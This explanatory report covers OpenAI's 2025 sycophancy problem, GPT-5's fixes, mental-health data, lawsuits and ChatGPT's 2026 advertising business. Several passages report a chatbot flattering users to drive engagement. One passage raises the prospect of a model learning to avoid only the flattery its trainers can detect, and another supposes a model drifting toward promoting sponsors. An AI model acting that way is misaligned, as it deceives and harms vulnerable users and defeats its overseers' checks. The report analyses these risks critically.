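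This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, and people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The random assignment does show that design affects use, since people averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. Yet for the same amount of use, people with either voice did slightly better than those with text, though this advantage faded among the heaviest users.

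In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary users by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collecting 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT for fairly neutral tasks, and only a minority thought of it as a friend, but a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Averaging over all users would hide this group, and a company counting daily users would treat its members as successes. In its account of the April update, OpenAI admitted that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of how it approved models.

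### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies train models. OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, this time to reduce flattery. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's own early measurements, and a model may learn to avoid only the flattery that its trainers can detect. VentureBeat had earlier quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute making a similar point about GPT-4o, that people noticed the problem because the model was so bad at flattery.

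Outside OpenAI, psychiatrists at Stanford working with Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

In October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Many would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures don't measure harm that it caused. They also leave out vulnerable people who show no clear signs, and mental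 health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk.

OpenAI also reported that an October update had cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller improvement, 39% to 52%, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Some users hated the safer model, GPT-5. They found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. On the forum LessWrong, Newgas suggested that OpenAI might conclude that much of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy rather than quality. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

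That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red," which put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported.

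OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company wants to help users thrive and looks at whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." This defense is reasonable for most users, who return because ChatGPT helps them with their work or studies. But a count of returning users doesn't separate them from people who can't stop using it. The defense is also hard to reconcile with a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that, according to The Decoder, described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

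### Commercial pressure or a gap in testing?

OpenAI attributes the April episode to a gap in its testing. Willison (2025) largely agreed and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model. If this explanation is right, a good sycophancy test would have stopped HH. The quick rollback and the improvement in GPT-5 support this view.

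Critics put more weight on commercial pressure. The *Tech Brief*, written by former technologists at US government agencies, notes that OpenAI had lost safety staff and reportedly cut the time for safety testing in the weeks before the update. Ten days before the HH release, OpenAI had also dropped mass manipulation from the risks it checks before launching a model. The timing looks bad, but more time spent on the same safety tests would probably not have caught flattery, because they mostly concerned malicious users.

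The better evidence for commercial pressure is what OpenAI did and didn't measure. It had tracked return visits since 2023 but still had no sycophancy test in 2025, although its staff had discussed the problem and its rival Anthropic had shown how to test for it. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so having a commercial product doesn't rule out such a test. A company tends to build the measurements its managers ask for, and OpenAI's managers asked about use sooner than about sycophancy.

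Both the importance of daily use and the missing test are needed to explain what happened. OpenAI would hardly have trained GPT-5 to be less flattering if it had cared only about use. But the missing test can't have been the only trouble, because the pressure should have eased once OpenAI had one. Instead, within about two months of GPT-5's release, Turley was treating the safer model's lack of appeal as an emergency. The missing test explains why nobody could measure the problem in April, and the importance of daily use helps explain why OpenAI followed the metrics it did have. This pressure arose without advertising, which ChatGPT did not yet carry. Subscriptions give a company some reason to limit use, but OpenAI also needed growth to justify its valuation and to raise billions of dollars from investors.

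### The promise and the lawsuits

OpenAI has kept part of its promise about launches. It published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. It is much harder to tell whether a bad result would stop a release. Neither document describes a model that OpenAI held back because of its behavior, and outsiders would not normally hear about one. The *Tech Brief* complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had not let anyone independent check its fixes.

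The lawsuits against OpenAI may make more of the record public. Raine's parents sued for wrongful death in August 2025, and their case is to go before a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026). More suits have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one, from a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide, as part of "mounting litigation." On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs will have to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed to these deaths, which is difficult when someone was already in distress. Internal messages could still show who approved HH and what the testers had told them.

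## Advertising in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

ChatGPT carried no ads during the sycophancy episode, and Altman hoped to keep it that way. "I kind of just don't like ads that much," he told Thompson in the March 2025 interview on Stratechery, adding that he would rather charge a lot of money for an automated software engineer. He didn't rule ads out, but he preferred a commission of about 2% on purchases of products found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, with no payment ever changing which products it recommended. Thompson answered that most people won't pay for software that makes them more productive, and that OpenAI was already late.

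By December 2025 Thompson was more impatient. OpenAI had signed deals for over a trillion dollars of computing, and he called its refusal to sell ads "a dereliction of business duty." Google's new model, Gemini 3, had beaten OpenAI's best on many benchmarks. Thompson argued on Stratechery that OpenAI's remaining advantage was the habits of its 800 million weekly users, which a rival would have to change one person at a time. He thought advertising would strengthen that position. It would fund a better free product, which would attract more people, who would use it more and give more feedback. Their responses to ads would also show what they buy, helping ChatGPT understand them and give them better answers. And because advertisers would pay, a user's budget would not limit what OpenAI could earn from that user.

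The argument about access is hard to dismiss, because someone has to pay for the free version. The claim about better answers is weaker. If the ads people click on shape the replies they get afterward, then advertising influences the answers, and OpenAI promised a month after this claim that this would never happen. OpenAI was also trying to get people "using it more" when it released the flattering model in April 2025.

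### The launch

OpenAI announced its plans on January 16, 2026, in a post by Fidji Simo, a senior executive who had once run the Facebook app. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by paying for wider access.
- Ads do not influence answers, and they stay separate and labeled.
- Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data.
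- Users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and will always have some way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust ahead of revenue.

The test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can also switch ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognize a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. The concern is fair, because people whose questions about sleep or money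 are really about depression rarely say so.

### How an ad gets chosen

The software that picks ads runs separately from the software that writes replies, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system begins by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looking for ads with similar embeddings. A separate language model then reads the conversation and selects candidates from the results.

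The candidate ads go into an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. If a meal-kit company bids $4 and scores 0.5, while a grocer bids $3 and scores 0.8, the grocer wins by 2.4 to 2.0. The grocer pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up (2.0 divided by 0.8). Google has run its ad auctions in a similar way since 2002.

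The winning ad appears under the answer with a "sponsored" label. The model that wrote the answer has no information about which ad appears, according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarized an interview with Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business. If a user asks about the ad, ChatGPT will reply that it has no information about it, unless the user presses a button that adds the ad to the conversation.

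So an advertiser can't buy a sentence in a reply, which separates ads from answers more strongly than a label alone. But this separation doesn't cover training. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model, one of which tends to end its answers with a few product suggestions, and people click on more ads after those answers. If OpenAI counts that revenue in that version's favor, the model will drift toward promoting shopping, even if its input never included an ad. OpenAI's principles forbid this, and there is no evidence that it has happened. But the April 2025 update went wrong in a similar way, and the center at NYU Stern points out that users can't inspect the training to check.

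Outsiders could test part of the promise. If free users get the same model whether their ads are on or off, a researcher can ask the same questions many times from both kinds of account and compare the answers. This would detect ads that changed replies as they were generated, but it would miss a bias from training, which would be the same in both groups.

### What changed after launch

OpenAI has not withdrawn any of the five principles, but its advertising has changed considerably within them. In January it planned to match ads to "your current conversation," which is contextual advertising. By launch day the system also used past chats and past responses to ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) says that ads can reflect a user's "broader interests and preferences," depending on the country and the user's settings. This is profile-based advertising that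 users can turn off. The same post mentions custom audiences, a term that in online advertising usually means lists of people an advertiser already knows.

What advertisers pay also came to matter more in deciding which ads appear. At launch, OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. In May, it added a self-service Ads Manager and let advertisers bid per click, and by August most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Advertisers expect the same from Google. With these changes, OpenAI earns more when it gets better at predicting what a person will do.

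Ads now appear in more places too. Top Growth Marketing's *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, a guide for advertisers, said that ads did not appear right after image generation. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with a business's sponsored agent. The promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT's own replies but can hardly cover a sponsor's agent. Some users will presumably lose track of which one they are talking to.

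The fifth principle, a promise not to maximize time spent, has the weakest support. When OpenAI listed in February what would "always remain true," it included independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not this promise. The promise was also narrow, because a company can avoid maximizing time spent and still try to increase its daily users, which was the goal of Turley's "Code Orange" memo three months before the announcement.

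### How much money it makes

ChatGPT's ads reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion in under 200 days and had spread to 89 countries by October. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer as saying that the run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. Cyber Monday is one of the year's busiest online shopping days, so $2 billion is the safer estimate of the underlying run rate.

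OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion, Mills (2026) wrote in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and about the same at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Ads therefore supply 4% of revenue at the lower ad run rate and 6% at the higher one. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, $3 billion a year in ads is $2.50 per user. Meta made $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from ads, or about $57 for each of its around 3.5 billion daily users. Google doesn't say how many people use its search engine, but its search business took in more than $200 billion in 2025, which is over $40 per user even if five billion people use it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since its user count includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries that had ads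 for only a few months, but the gap with Meta is still more than twentyfold.

OpenAI's ad business is doing very well for its first year. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) estimated in September that it would collect half a billion dollars in its first full year, compared with $169 million for Google and $80 million for Facebook after adjusting for inflation. Later run rates suggest this estimate was too low. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported figures and stays between $2 billion and $3 billion through the winter, first-year revenue will be a little over $1 billion.

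OpenAI had promised much more: $2.5 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth. Battelle calculates that growing as fast as Google did would leave it $67 billion short of the second target. He also doubts that it can grow that fast, because Google and Facebook started when companies spent about 5% of their marketing budgets online. That share is now over 70%, and Google and Meta take more than half of all digital ad spending, so OpenAI has to win customers from them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies were complaining about poor results from ChatGPT ads only days before OpenAI announced its milestone. OpenAI responded with examples it had chosen itself, including a retailer that earned back three times what it spent.

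### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how its models were built and priced and on early safety policies, resigned the week the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong, and accepts that it can pay for access many people could not otherwise afford. She objects to basing ads on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no agenda of its own. She writes that such ads could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand."

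She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later versions would not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. Her precedent was Facebook, which had abolished user votes and broken privacy promises. She thought OpenAI's principles might already be eroding, given reports that it optimized for daily users.

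Ten months is a short time in which to judge the forecast in Hitzig's essay, but the evidence so far partly supports it. OpenAI has kept its published rules, but it now uses more personal information for each ad and has begun to narrow the exclusions. But OpenAI mentioned personalization, and a way to turn it off, in its first announcement. Facebook is also an imperfect precedent, because advertising did not cause all of its privacy failures.

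She proposed three alternatives to the choice between ads and high prices:

- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI to do work people once did would pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everyone else, much as US phone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- **Ads with binding oversight.** A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations can inform ads, and what counts as a change of policy. German law gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, which shows that a government can require this kind of representation.
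- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would hold their data. In MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, members store health records and decide case by case whether researchers may see them.

The surcharge is the simplest option, but a lab that imposed it alone would lose business customers to rivals. The phone fund works because every carrier has to pay. The cooperative would need general rules, since nobody can approve each ad separately. Oversight most directly addresses Hitzig's complaint that OpenAI can rewrite its principles whenever it likes. OpenAI's history is discouraging here, since its board could not keep Altman out after firing him in 2023.

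OpenAI responds to this kind of worry by pointing to its other income. Simo wrote that subscriptions and business sales were already strong, and that starting with principles would let the company align its incentives with what users want. Awan told reporters in May that paid placements don't affect the model's answers, according to Quartz (2026). In his interview, he said every proposed change must fit an internal rubric, which rules out ads that are useful but creepy. OpenAI also reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish those measures, and six weeks is too short to detect a gradual loss of trust.

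At today's numbers, OpenAI's other income is a sound reason to expect it to keep its advertising rules. A company that gets 94% of its revenue from other sources would be foolish to risk its reputation for the 6% it gets from ads. But the fifth-year target for ads is twice everything OpenAI now earns, and if ad revenue comes anywhere near that, the company would have a reason to take the risk. Falling well short could be just as bad for the rules, because loosening them would be an obvious way to catch up.

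### Thompson's opposite complaint

Thompson hated the ads as well, for nearly the opposite reason. "They're terrible," he told Collison in the Stratechery interview in January 2026, after OpenAI had announced them. He objected that because OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation, it can sell one only when a user happens to raise a subject that an advertiser wants. He also thought an ad that matches the answer makes the user wonder whether it shaped the answer, however firmly OpenAI denies it. Thompson would prefer ads unrelated to the conversation. He thinks OpenAI should build an understanding of each user, as Meta does, and show people things they didn't know they wanted.

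This was a change of emphasis from ten months earlier, when Thompson told Altman that even "the dumbest advertising ever" would be very well targeted in ChatGPT because people type so much into it.

Thompson is probably right that an ad related to the answer raises more suspicion than one based on the user's profile. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe and sees an ad for hot sauce underneath has reason to wonder whether the advertiser influenced the recipe, while an ad for running shoes raises no such doubt. But that doubt is useful to the user. Profile-based ads make a conflict of interest harder to see but no less likely, since a model trained to favor sponsors could still do so when the ad beside its answer is unrelated.

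Collison asked whether a user's profile would include the content of all their conversations. Thompson didn't answer directly and turned to what Google could do with Gemini. When Collison suggested that very accurate ads might unsettle people, Thompson called that "a made-up concern." Hitzig thinks those conversations are what needs protecting. OpenAI keeps them from advertisers, but that doesn't meet her objection, because OpenAI itself can still use them to work out when someone is easiest to persuade.

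Thompson and Hitzig disagree mainly about whether users' behavior amounts to consent. Thompson thinks people who keep using a free service have accepted its terms. Hitzig thinks users confided in ChatGPT under different terms, before it had ads. It would help to know how many users have turned personalization off, and whether they had to search for the setting. OpenAI's current system keeps the visible link that bothers Thompson and, where personalization is on, also draws on the record that worries Hitzig.

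### How the 2023 forecasts fared

Thompson's main forecast, that ChatGPT would make OpenAI the next great consumer technology company, has come true. His belief that habit would keep people using ChatGPT has also held up. Its weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion in the year Google was expected to catch up.

Thompson was wrong about plugins, which OpenAI dropped, but his guess about OpenAI selling the default plugin in each category came close. OpenAI now auctions the space under an answer and can use past chats to choose the ad. With Sponsored Agents, the winning advertiser also gets a conversation with the user. Unlike the sale Thompson imagined, the auction doesn't decide which company ChatGPT relies on to answer the question.

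In March 2025, Altman had a different successor to plugins in mind. People would sign in to other companies' services with an OpenAI account, as they do with a Google account, and take their customized model and credits with them. Thompson warned him that a company struggles to be both a platform and an Aggregator.

Thompson's advice to cut back the API has held up worst. OpenAI kept the API, and business customers became a major source of growth. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. The *Scoop* article overstated total revenue by $20 billion, so its other numbers may also be unreliable. Still, ads would have to grow many times over to matter as much as subscriptions and business sales do.

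### Anthropic without ads

Anthropic says it will never put ads in its chatbot, Claude, and it attacked the idea in Super Bowl commercials in February 2026. Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and said it makes an expensive product for "rich people," according to AIChief. He also said more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States.

Altman's numbers account for much of the difference, since neither Anthropic nor Google has had to support a billion mostly non-paying users with revenue from the chatbot itself. As Hitzig points out, Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and Anthropic makes its money in another way, so giving up ads costs it little. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, said that Gemini would not follow ChatGPT in adding ads, which Thompson found "hilarious" because ads elsewhere at Google fund Gemini.

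Anthropic's success counts against the idea that OpenAI needed a mass audience to compete. Altman said in 2025 that a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model, but by September 2026 Battelle described OpenAI as "lapped" by Anthropic. Selling to businesses also creates pressures, however, such as the need to release capable models before rivals do. Thompson argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's belief in its own safety lets it justify aggressive business conduct, a temptation unrelated to ads.
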